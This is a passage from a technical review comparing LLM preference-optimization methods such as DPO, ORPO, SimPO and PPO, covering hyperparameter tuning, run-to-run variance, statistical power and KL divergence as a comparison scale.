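Gorbatovski and colleagues studied how much of the apparent difference between offline losses came from the training recipe. Most of these methods start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, but ORPO and ASFT were designed to train a base model in one stage by adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss to a preference loss.

In a test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one-stage ORPO had a length-corrected win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction following. Applying ORPO's preference loss after a separate fine-tuning stage, with the fine-tuning term removed, raised the win rate to 24.1%. DPO scored 23.4% from the same starting point. DPO would therefore have led by almost 9 points under the original recipes, but it ties with the revised ORPO within measurement error.

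ASFT improved less, from 14.5% to 16.4%. ORPO scored only 13.4% when the fine-tuning term stayed in the loss after the separate stage, so extra training wasn't enough by itself. Reward–KL curves can't easily describe this change because one-stage and two-stage training start from different models, and KL is measured from the starting model.

The original ORPO and ASFT losses also had no β, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues added β and tuned it. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the GPT-4 win rate by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter model and different fine-tuning data, the gains were 3.5 and 8.3 points. ORPO scored 28.3% on that test, slightly above DPO's 26.8%. Without the gain from tuning β, ORPO would have been about 2 points below DPO.

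The full comparison covered eight losses, most with at least six values of β and three or four learning rates. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes one score up and the other down separately.

| Loss | Type | Best setting | Mean of best three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
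| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.25% | 25.67% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.18% | 27.07% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.65% | 26.99% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.82% | 26.16% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.21% | 22.51% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.19% | 22.75% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.15% | 22.52% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.82% | 20.26% |

ORPO ranks first among the pairwise losses by its best setting but last by the average of its best three. The best scores have standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 points, so they don't support a firm order within this group. The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses is more robust, since every pairwise loss scores higher than every pointwise one on both measures.

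This split would be unusual by chance. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, it gave the largest difference on all four quality measures (permutation test, p = 1/70, or 0.014). The four measures come from the same trained models, however, so the four results are not independent. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the groups differed by only half a point on the length-corrected win rate (p = 0.057), and on summaries seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons.

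The lead of pairwise methods at 8 billion parameters seems to come from a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence and found that pairwise methods dominated the Pareto front, though the confidence intervals overlapped. They selected the best learning rate at each β before drawing the curves. Their KL values may be slightly off because they sampled at a temperature of 0.9 from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

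Their explanation is that pointwise losses make the model use some of its capacity to adjust the overall level of scores for each prompt, which does nothing to rank the responses. Adding the same amount to both responses' scores generally changes a pointwise loss but leaves a pairwise loss unchanged. In a toy experiment with very small networks and built-in differences between prompts, the gap between the two types of loss was clearest at intermediate sizes. The smallest networks did about equally badly with either type, and the largest had enough capacity to both adjust the score levels and rank the responses.

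A second test used math problems with checkable answers, so it needed no judge. Qwen models with 14 billion parameters averaged 31.5% to 32.8% across six benchmarks when trained with the four pairwise losses, and 30.8% to 31.0% when trained with the four pointwise losses. At 7 billion parameters, the two groups' scores overlapped.

Gorbatovski and colleagues then changed one component at a time. They took the formulas that two other methods use to score a response and used each in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The pairwise loss did better with both scores, by 0.9 and 2.4 points at 14 billion parameters. *RainbowPO*, by Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), also treats DPO variants as collections of parts and presents a framework for combining their improvements.

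They conclude that the pairwise structure matters more than the score, but one of their own results seems to conflict with this. Replacing DPO's score with one based on the reverse ratio of probabilities, while keeping the loss pairwise, lowered average accuracy from 32.8% to 28.4%, a bigger change than switching from pairwise to pointwise made. However, they tried only one learning rate for the replacement at this size and four for DPO, so a lack of tuning could explain part of the drop.

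Even this careful study didn't tune every loss equally. It tried only one learning rate for SimPO at 8 billion parameters, and it skipped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO in the Llama runs because their results were already getting worse as the rate fell. Three of the four pointwise losses did best at that lowest rate, so they might have improved further at an even lower one. At 14 billion parameters, seven of the eight main losses did best at the lowest rate. Testing a wider range of rates could narrow or widen the pairwise lead.

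### Good results away from the best setting

A method's best result is less useful to someone who can do only a few training runs. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) criticize papers that tune their new method with a grid search but leave the baseline at default settings. Their own comparison of DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO (DPO with each log-ratio divided by response length) took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours. They trained Phi-3 Medium on one dataset of safety and helpfulness preferences, tested it on prompts from another, and used a separate reward model as the gold evaluator.

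At their best settings, the three methods had gold rewards within about 0.05 points of each other. SimPO and LN-DPO reached theirs at a lower KL divergence, but their models' responses were also shorter, so the lower KL may not indicate a better curve.

| Best run of each method | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 119.8 | 100.8 | 92.4 |
| KL per response (nats) | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
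| KL per token (nats) | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The last row gives the mean KL divided by the mean length. On that measure, SimPO's KL is about the same as DPO's, so its lower KL per response comes from its shorter responses. LN-DPO has a lower KL on both measures. These KL values are approximate too, because Ahrabian and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the least likely tokens.

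SimPO also had more chances to find a good run. It has an additional setting, a target margin between the two responses, so the grid contained 24 combinations of its own settings for each learning rate and number of epochs, compared with 5 for DPO. If two methods were equally good and their scores varied normally between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 24 runs would be expected to score 3.9 points above the average and the best of 5 only 2.3. The method with 24 runs would appear 1.6 points better just because it was tried more often.

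DPO's performance dropped sharply between its best run and its 75th-percentile run, while the other two methods' performance dropped less. DPO won 47.5% of direct comparisons with SimPO when both used their best settings, and 44.3% when both used their 75th-percentile settings.

Much of DPO's weakness seems to have come from runs that stayed close to the reference policy. Ahrabian and colleagues found that many DPO runs failed to learn anything beyond that policy, which also gave DPO a lower KL than its rivals when its weaker runs were included. These runs may have been following a good reward–KL curve but stopped too early. They are still a problem for a developer with a small budget, but they don't show that DPO has a lower frontier.

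How fragile a method looks also depends on the range of settings tested. A grid with many very high values of β will contain many DPO runs that hardly train. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' grid, by contrast, methods with a reference policy, including DPO, were generally more stable than those without one. At 8 billion parameters, results across the top three settings varied most for ORPO, while DPO and SimPO had similar variation.

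Advice on settings conflicts in the same way. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend a β of 1 to 1.5 for SimPO. They suspect that their best values were lower than those in the original SimPO work because of differences in the length of training responses. *RePO* (2025) reports that SimPO kept improving on two other models as β rose from 1 to 10, though the gains leveled off near 10. *Dr. SoW* (2024), which used SimPO to compare sources of preference labels, repeated the search over learning rate and β for every dataset because SimPO's training was unstable. Otherwise, a dataset could have looked worse only because the settings didn't suit it.

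Learning rates also transfer poorly. The original ORPO work recommended 8·10⁻⁶. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) found that this rate significantly damaged performance on math problems, and got its best ORPO results at 5·10⁻⁷, one-sixteenth as high. ORPO would have looked like a poor choice for math at the recommended rate, but at the lower rate it had the highest scores of any fine-tuning method on one of the paper's data sources, with 79.0% on grade-school problems and 50.8% on harder ones.

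Several newer methods try to reduce this dependence by adjusting β automatically. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two. β-DPO changes β according to the quality of the preference pairs, and ε-DPO changes it for each pair based on how the model's preferences respond to slightly higher and lower values. Both have their own settings, including β-DPO's data filter and the size of ε-DPO's adjustment. They may be easier to tune than ordinary DPO, but their published gains should be measured against DPO with a well-chosen β.

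### PPO against DPO

The dispute over PPO and DPO shows that improving one side of a comparison can change the winner. In the 2023 sentiment experiment, DPO beat even a version of PPO that received the gold reward directly. In 2024, two groups put more work into PPO and found that it beat DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues worked on its implementation in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, and Ivison, Wang and colleagues worked on the reward model and the data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

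Summarizing the two studies together, Ahrabian and colleagues report that PPO led by about 1% averaged across benchmarks when both methods learned from the same data, and that its potential lead was about 10% with a gold reward model. Judging by the offline losses above, tuning could easily produce a 1% lead. Without KL measurements, we also can't rule out that the lead came from a better stopping point.

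The larger lead depends on better information as well as better training. A gold reward model provides information about quality that the original preference pairs may not contain. DPO can't use a reward model directly, but a researcher could use the same model to relabel DPO's pairs, or to label fresh responses for an online version of DPO. Without that step, the method trained against the gold reward model gets a better training signal than DPO.

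PPO later did well after others improved its implementation, so the code and settings used in the 2023 experiment probably account for at least part of PPO's shortfall on movie reviews.

The later sweep by Spangher and colleagues found the opposite, with PPO trailing an online version of DPO by about 10 points on both tasks. They also cite a 2024 study by Ahmadian and colleagues in which simpler REINFORCE-style methods outperformed PPO under certain conditions. They describe that study's search over settings as somewhat limited and make a similar complaint about the work that favored PPO.

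Their own grid didn't search PPO thoroughly either. It varied only the learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature, leaving out several other important PPO settings, such as the clipping range and the number of passes over each batch of responses. Even though both methods get the same number of runs, 27 combinations cover less of what matters for PPO than for DPO.

Whether that is unfair to PPO depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to know which algorithm has the higher frontier should give PPO a larger search. But a developer who is limited to 27 runs will face the same difficulty with PPO that arose in this sweep, and may get a better model from DPO even if a fully tuned PPO would beat it.

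## How much does the best true quality vary from run to run?

Two runs of the same method with identical settings can reach different peak gold rewards, because chance affects both training and evaluation. Published measurements of this variation are hard to find. The closest evidence is for final win rates and accuracy on math problems, where repeated runs commonly have a standard deviation of 2 or 3 points, which is at least as large as many of the gaps between well-tuned methods.

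### Where the variation comes from

For methods that use a reward model, the first source of randomness is the training of that model. The random seed sets the order of the preference pairs and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. Two reward models trained on the same data with different seeds therefore make somewhat different mistakes, and a policy may exploit a flaw in one that the other doesn't have.

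Training the policy adds more variation. The policy seed sets the order of the prompts or preference pairs and the starting values of any new parameters. Online methods also sample responses during training, and each batch changes the model that generates the next batch, so the difference between two runs can grow as training continues. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't sample responses, so if it starts from an existing model and adds no new parameters, runs may differ only in data order.

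The remaining variation comes from evaluation. A checkpoint's gold reward is an average over a limited set of prompts, usually with randomly sampled responses. If gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 across responses, the standard error of this average is 0.06 with 256 prompts and 0.02 with 2,000. An LLM judge can add more noise, because its verdict may change when the same pair is judged again or presented in the opposite order.

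Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error of J judges as

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

where σ² is the variance of one judge's error and ρ is the average correlation between judges' errors. With more judges the first term shrinks toward zero, but the second grows toward ρσ². When they tested panels of four judges, each panel was worth only about 1.5 independent judges.

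More prompts and judges reduce evaluation noise, but they can't reduce the differences between trained models. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning with two reward objectives, three seeds each, and measured an effect on behavior that it calls a dependence gap. The effect was statistically significant in every run, but with the accuracy objective its sign changed between seeds (+0.046, −0.070 and +0.110). The other objective gave values from +0.063 to +0.110, and the variation between runs was larger than the difference between the objectives. A significance test on one model's outputs shows that an effect is real for that model, but the next run may not reproduce it. The dependence gap isn't a measure of gold reward, but the same reasoning applies to a win rate measured on one checkpoint.

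### Reward models that differ only by seed

The most direct evidence about reward-model seeds comes from the ensemble experiment by Coste and colleagues. The five reward models in each ensemble differed only by random seed, but when used individually for best-of-n, some led to overoptimization and others didn't. Best-of-n trains no policy, so a policy seed can't explain the difference.

Validation loss, the usual check on a reward model, did not predict which reward models would be overoptimized. The one with the highest loss avoided overoptimization, while others with lower losses did not. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence to the contrary, that two reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, but their reward models differed greatly in size and amount of training data. Validation loss may predict differences in robustness across such a wide range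 of models without predicting the smaller differences between seeds.

Coste and colleagues plot the individual curves but don't report the spread of their peaks. Their final win rates are a rough substitute, because the spread among final policies may differ from the spread at the peak. They compared a PPO policy trained on a cautious ensemble with policies trained on each of the five single reward models. Across the five opponents, the ensemble's win rate had a standard deviation of 3.4 points with clean labels and 3.1 points when a quarter of the labels were wrong. For best-of-n, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The PPO win rates are averages over three policy seeds, so most of their spread probably comes from the reward models.

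The variation between PPO seeds was low enough that Coste and colleagues used a single policy seed for most of their other plots. If this is typical, repeating only the policy training underestimates the variation from run to run. Changing the reward model's fine-tuning seed may not capture all of it either. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before reward-model fine-tuning. This suggests reward models built from separately pretrained models vary in more ways than those that share pretraining.

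### Why the height and position of the peak both vary

Gao and colleagues fitted the curve R = d(a − b log d) to their PPO runs. On this curve, a small difference between reward models can become a large one at the peak. Method A from the earlier example has a = 1 and b = 0.4, and we can suppose that different reward-model seeds change b by 5% in either direction, a figure invented for this example.

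| b | Gold reward at KL 4 | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak | Gold reward at KL 54.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 26 | 1.77 |
| 0.40 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 20 | 1.48 |
| 0.42 | 1.42 | 1.67 | 16 | 1.18 |

At KL 4, the three runs have almost the same score. Their peak scores differ by 0.27, and their scores at KL 54.6 differ by 0.59. The spread of final scores can therefore underestimate the spread of peak scores if the runs stop early, and overestimate it if they continue well past the peak.

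The KL at the peak varies proportionally more than the peak's height. For this curve, a 5% change in b moves the peak's KL by roughly 25% but its height by only about 8%. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL when trained against reward models of the same size. This suggests the peak's position depends more on the reward model than on the policy, which is another reason to repeat reward-model training too.

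Even if every run followed the same curve, noisy scores would make the peak hard to locate because the curve is nearly flat at the top. With b = 0.4, gold reward stays within about 0.05 of its maximum from KL 12 to KL 31, so evaluation noise of that size could place the apparent peak almost anywhere in this range. Two studies that report peaks at KL 15 and KL 28 may have measured the same curve.

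When runs peak at different KLs, the peak of their averaged curve is also lower than the average of their peaks. Suppose half of the reward models give b = 0.3 and half give b = 0.5. The individual runs peak at gold rewards of 3.09 and 1.36, an average of 2.23. But those peaks occur at KLs of 106 and 7.4, and the averaged curve never rises above 1.79. A developer who stops every run at the same KL can therefore average at most 1.79, and would have to find each run's own peak to average 2.23.

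Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, come closest to measuring this variation directly. They studied iterated RLHF, in which a team repeatedly collects preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrains the reward model and trains the policy again. In each round, they trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for 6,000 steps and, every 300 steps, scored it on 2,000 held-out instructions with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They ran eight seeds for every configuration except one, which had four, and note that three is usual.

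Their main plots group the checkpoints from all seeds into bands of KL and show the mean and standard deviation in each band. Separate plots show the individual seeds, some of which overoptimized badly. One variant started each new round from a policy moved only part of the way toward the last round's result. This improved gold reward on average, but it couldn't recover the seeds that had already overoptimized strongly.

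Wolf and colleagues don't report how much peak gold reward varied from run to run, and neither do Coste and colleagues or Gao and colleagues. Anyone who wants the standard deviation would have to compute it from the underlying runs.

### Why a reported peak is usually too high

A reported peak is the highest of several noisy scores, so it is partly luck. Suppose a run has 5 equally good checkpoints whose scores have independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the highest score will be 1.16 standard deviations above their true level. With 10 checkpoints the excess is 1.54, and with 20 it is 1.87.

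Afrin and Shihab prove a limit in a closely related setting, where a judge with noisy scores picks the best of K responses. The expected value of the largest error is at most √(2 log K) standard deviations if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, even if they are correlated. For K = 20 this gives 2.45 standard deviations, somewhat above the exact value for independent normal noise.

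Correlated noise between checkpoints reduces the bias. If every pair has the same noise correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, the highest of 20 checkpoints exceeds the true level by 0.93 standard deviations instead of 1.87. Checkpoints scored on the same prompts usually have correlated noise, because an unusually easy set of prompts raises all their scores together. That shared error can still make the whole run's scores too high or too low, but it doesn't affect how the checkpoints rank against each other.

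The bias can still be large when evaluations are small. A win rate measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of 3.1 points. If the noise were independent across checkpoints, the best of 20 equally good checkpoints would look 5.8 points too good, and the best of 5 would look 3.6 points too good. Wolf and colleagues also had about 20 checkpoints per run, but their 2,000 instructions would have made the noise much smaller.

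Real checkpoints differ in quality, and those far from the peak have little chance of scoring highest. The figures for 5, 10 and 20 checkpoints are therefore closer to a worst case. The bias also largely cancels when comparing two methods if both have the same number of checkpoints and equally noisy scores.

Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes the bias due to prompt noise, but not the bias due to luck in training. If a team trains five policies and reports the best one, that policy may be as good as its fresh score suggests, but the score overstates what someone else should expect from a single run of the method.

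### Twenty DPO variants with five seeds each

The largest multi-seed comparison of DPO variants is a single-author preprint, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026). Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 related losses, with five seeds each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to grade-school math problems. Li measured the final models' accuracy on 1,319 test problems, not their peak gold reward.

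None of the 19 alternatives was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. The correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19, giving 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at this threshold, and it was worse.

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
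| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

This doesn't show that the other losses are equal to DPO. The 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points before correction and from about −2 to 10 after it, so the data are compatible with no advantage and with a very large one. Four of the 19 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, when chance would produce about one if all the losses were equal. But the comparisons all use the same five DPO runs, so an unlucky set of DPO seeds would make several alternatives look better at once. Even so, the preprint's conclusion that the gains from changing the loss are "negligible" is stronger than its data support.

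Li also states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect. That can't be right for comparisons with DPO if DPO's accuracy varies by 2.27 points between seeds. If both methods varied that much, five runs of each would detect a 1-point difference only about 10% of the time.

### A bug that made every seed the same

Li found that many of the study's runs with different seeds were exact copies of each other. DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. The training code used PyTorch's DistributedSampler to set the order of the data. DistributedSampler has its own seed, which is 0 by default, and the code never passed the run's seed to it. The runs therefore started from the same pretrained model and did the same calculations on the same data in the same order, which produced identical models.

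After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. DPO scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, all below the original figure, although the earlier summary had made it look extremely stable. SimPO averaged 38.7%, compared with 43.4% from the copied runs. For all five methods, the original score was above the new average, perhaps because the default data order happened to be a good one.

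The preprint reports a standard deviation of 0.61 points for DPO in this rerun, about a quarter of the 2.27 in the larger study. The 0.61 comes from dividing the sum of the squared deviations by the number of runs. Dividing by one less than the number of runs, the usual way to estimate variation from a sample, gives 0.75. Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval is 0.4 to 4.7 around 0.75 and 1.4 to 6.5 around 2.27, so the two estimates are compatible.

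The larger study may still contain copied runs. Li reports that all five seeds ended with exactly the same training loss for 12 of the 20 losses, and attributes this to the sampler. Yet the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds is at least 0.6 points for every loss. Identical models should get nearly identical scores here, because the evaluation always used the most likely next token. Li doesn't explain the mismatch, so it's unclear how much of DPO's 2.27-point spread comes from training.

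The bug also affects the preprint's most striking result. SimPO was the worst method with the 1.5-billion-parameter model but the best with a 7-billion-parameter one, where it scored 85.8% and DPO scored 83.9%. The table lists a standard deviation of exactly zero for both, which suggests that each score comes from only one distinct run. The seed could easily account for SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO, but it is less likely to explain the 9-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning at that size.

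### Settings and stopping points in the same study

Repeating a run shows how stable a method is at the chosen settings, but those settings may not suit every method. Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ throughout and didn't tune the losses separately. The preprint reports using each variant's published default settings, but it lists the same β of 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO.

For SimPO, 0.1 is at most a tenth of the values that worked best in the tuning studies described earlier, and the values used in the SimPO paper were apparently even higher.

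SimPO's loss multiplies the difference in average log-probability per token by β, then subtracts a target margin, which Li set to 0.5. With a β of 0.1, the model reaches the target only when the preferred response's tokens are on average 5 nats more likely than the rejected response's, or about 148 times as likely. Until then, each pair's gradient weight barely falls, from 62% of its maximum at a difference of zero to 60% at 1 nat per token. Training therefore keeps pushing nearly every pair apart, and SimPO has no reference policy to limit how far the model moves.

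This could explain much of SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters, but the same β gave the best score at 7 billion. At that size Li trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have kept the model closer to its starting point. Li reports no KL divergences for these runs, so we can't tell how far any of the models moved.

In the comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, the scores for GSPO and CISPO, two online methods related to GRPO, come from a checkpoint after the first of three epochs, unlike the other scores. GSPO scored 39.6%, while a version of GRPO that applies its loss token by token scored 58.0%. Li attributes this gap to the loss, but unequal training may account for part of it. The 20 DPO variants aren't marked as stopping early, so this problem doesn't appear to affect them.

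All runs answered the same test problems, so the spread between seeds also leaves out most of the uncertainty from the choice of problems. For a score near 50%, that uncertainty is about 1.4 points. Much of it cancels when comparing two models on the same problems, but it matters for a claim about math ability in general.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation s between runs, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 0.05 threshold. The number of runs needed for each method is approximately

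n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s²/δ² ≈ 15.7 · s²/δ².

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of runs needed, and so does halving the difference.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method to detect a 1-point difference | Difference that 5 runs per method can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 points | 6 | 1.1 points |
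| 0.75 points | 9 | 1.3 points |
| 2.27 points | 81 | 4.0 points |

For small numbers of runs, the formula slightly underestimates how many are needed, and an exact calculation adds about one run per method. Testing many methods at once requires more runs. With the threshold corrected for 19 comparisons and a standard deviation of 2.27, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 153 runs per method.

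Showing that two methods are equal also takes many runs. A researcher must first choose a difference small enough to ignore, then show that the true difference is smaller. If that limit is 1 point and the standard deviation is 2.27, the researcher needs about 89 runs per method for an 80% chance of success, even if the methods are identical. Afrin and Shihab ran a small DPO experiment with three seeds and concluded that it could establish neither a benefit nor equivalence.

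Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce these numbers if a data order that helps one also tends to help the other. In the three-seed rerun by Li, IPO beat DPO by 3.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.56, compared with the 0.79 expected if the two methods' scores were unrelated. Three seeds are too few to show that this pattern is real, but matching seeds takes no extra compute.

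GPU time per run varies widely between experiments. One DPO run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU, so 81 runs would take 27 GPU-hours, plus evaluation. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, one seed took about 35 hours of training on an A100 GPU and another 18 hours of scoring with the gold model. At that rate, 81 seeds would take nearly 4,300 hours for each configuration. Small offline experiments can therefore include enough runs to detect a 1-point difference, while studies that retrain the reward model and run PPO will usually have only enough runs to detect larger differences.

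## Is KL divergence a fair common scale?

KL divergence is a reasonable scale for comparing how much reward methods get for a given departure from the reference policy. However, it is a poor measure of how much a method has optimized, and above a few nats it guarantees almost nothing about what else has changed in the model. The alternatives have their own problems, and some lead to different conclusions about the same runs.

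### Reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n

Gao and colleagues optimized against the same proxy reward models with PPO and with best-of-n. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise gold reward and to bring it down again. They concluded that researchers shouldn't use KL to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms, even though it gives clean trends within one algorithm.

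The two curves also have different shapes. For best-of-n, the fitted formula was

R(d) = d(a − b·d),

where d is again the square root of KL, and a and b are not the same constants as for PPO. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the reference policy's level at twice that d, which is four times the peak's KL. On the PPO curve, losing all the gains takes 7.4 times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, so the larger values tested a real prediction.

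The difference in KL may arise because PPO starts each update from where the last one ended, so its drift from the reference policy accumulates. Best-of-n picks among responses sampled from the reference policy, so it stays close to that policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites two later studies in which best-of-n also had a better reward–KL tradeoff than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

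All of this evidence comes from comparing training with a method that doesn't train the model. It doesn't show how unfair KL is for comparing PPO with DPO, since both change the model by gradient descent. But the same problem applies to any pair of methods, because KL counts every change in the policy, whether or not it affects reward.

In the earlier spelling example, suppose the reference policy writes 1% of its responses in British spelling. A policy that always uses British spelling, and is otherwise identical, has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference. That is more than twice the KL of best-of-16, yet the responses are no better. Suppose instead that the reference policy gives a dangerous answer once in a million responses, and training raises this to once in a hundred. Dangerous answers become 10,000 times as frequent, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats.

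### What KL still measures

The usual reply is that KL is meant to measure distance from a model whose behavior the developer already knows and mostly wants to keep, not effort. A method that reaches the same reward at a lower KL has changed the model less.

The exact solution from the first section makes this reply more precise. Take any policy π, and let π_r be the exact solution whose expected reward equals that of π. Then

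KL(π‖p) = KL(π_r‖p) + KL(π‖π_r).

If π and π_r have the same expected reward, then KL(π‖p) = KL(π_r‖p) + KL(π‖π_r). This is because log(π_r/p) is the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt, so its average is the same under both policies. KL(π_r‖p) is the smallest divergence from p at which any policy can reach that reward. KL(π‖π_r) is the excess, which equals the horizontal distance from π to the ideal frontier on a frontier plot.

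Gao and colleagues' result can then be read as showing that PPO's excess is much larger than best-of-n's. A developer may not care at all if the excess consists of British spelling, but may care a lot if it consists of a loss of knowledge or variety. The plot looks the same in both cases.

Beirami and colleagues defend using KL to measure what a policy gives up in exchange for reward. They argue, citing earlier work, that a small KL implies the policy has largely kept the reference policy's capabilities. For a small enough KL, this follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer is correct, to √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, accuracy can therefore change by at most 10 percentage points.

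At a KL divergence of 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows accuracy to change by 100 percentage points, and the sharper Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still allows 93. Drops this large are possible in practice. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time can lose that ability completely within 2.3 nats, by moving all its probability to the wrong answers it used to give 10% of the time. The frontier plots in the DPO literature often run from about 3 nats to 50, where neither inequality gives a useful guarantee.

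The guarantee also covers only the prompts used to measure the KL. A model that has moved 1 nat on Reddit posts may have moved much further on math problems. So lower KL at equal reward is a good reason to prefer a method when nothing else separates the candidates, but it doesn't replace testing the abilities a developer wants to keep.

### Best-of-n as a reference curve

Best-of-n is still useful on a frontier plot if readers treat it as a benchmark for the other curves rather than as an equal competitor. Its KL usually comes from the formula given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n.

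For a given response to a prompt, u is the share of the reference policy's responses whose reward is no higher. If the response is sampled from the reference policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n such values has density n·u^(n−1), so the log-ratio between best-of-n and the reference policy is log n + (n − 1)·log u. The KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over best-of-n responses. Log u averages −1/n for these responses, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 16, it is 2.773 − 0.938, or 1.84 nats.

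The derivation treats u as continuous, which assumes that the same response never comes up twice. Real models can produce the same response more than once, and Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is then only an upper bound on the true KL. Their example has two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-16 returns the worse response only if all 16 samples are that response, which has a probability of 1 in 65,536. The true KL is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84. As n grows, the formula keeps rising, while the true value never exceeds log 2, the limit in the first section's two-response example.

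The formula is accurate when every response is improbable. If the reference policy gives no response a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in 100,000, this bound is 0.005 nats for n = 16. For n = 1,000 it is 20 nats, which is too loose to be useful, but any particular long answer usually has a probability far below one in 100,000. The formula is therefore safe for open-ended writing at moderate n, but unreliable for short answers, classification, or prompts with one nearly certain response. For these, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference policy's probability for each selected response. The estimate never exceeds the formula's value.

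Overstating the KL of best-of-n shifts its curve to the right. Where gold reward is still rising, a trained method below the shifted curve is worse than best-of-n at the same KL, but a method slightly above it might not be better. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, any such error would have made PPO's disadvantage look smaller than it was.

If the reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, best-of-16 achieves 92% of the ideal gain. The best of 16 samples averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, while the most any policy could gain with a KL divergence of 1.84 nats is 1.92. If the vertical axis instead shows win rate against the reference policy, judged by the reward that selects the response, best-of-n can reach at most n/(n + 1), or 94% at n = 16, as Beirami and colleagues prove.

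The best-of-n curve covers only low KL values, though, because reaching K nats takes about e^(K+1) samples, and 20 nats would need 1.3 billion. A PPO run at KL 20 therefore has no measured best-of-n result to compare with, and extending the curve by its fitted formula would compare the PPO model with a best-of-n policy that nobody could run.

### Proxy reward and compute

Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as another measure of how much optimization has taken place, since PPO and best-of-n both directly maximize it. The two methods looked much more alike with proxy reward on the horizontal axis. PPO started with a wider gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needed more proxy reward to match best-of-n, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold reward. The choice of horizontal axis doesn't affect the height of a peak, so PPO's peak would be higher on any scale.

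Some methods would rank differently if the axis showed proxy reward instead of KL. The PPO runs with and without a KL penalty reach the same gold reward at a given KL, but the penalized runs need a higher proxy score to get there, so they rank lower when proxy reward is on the axis.

Proxy reward works as a common axis only when the methods share a reward model, and DPO doesn't have one. A researcher could score DPO's responses with PPO's reward model, but DPO wasn't trained against that model and had no chance to exploit its flaws, so the same score would mean something different for each method.

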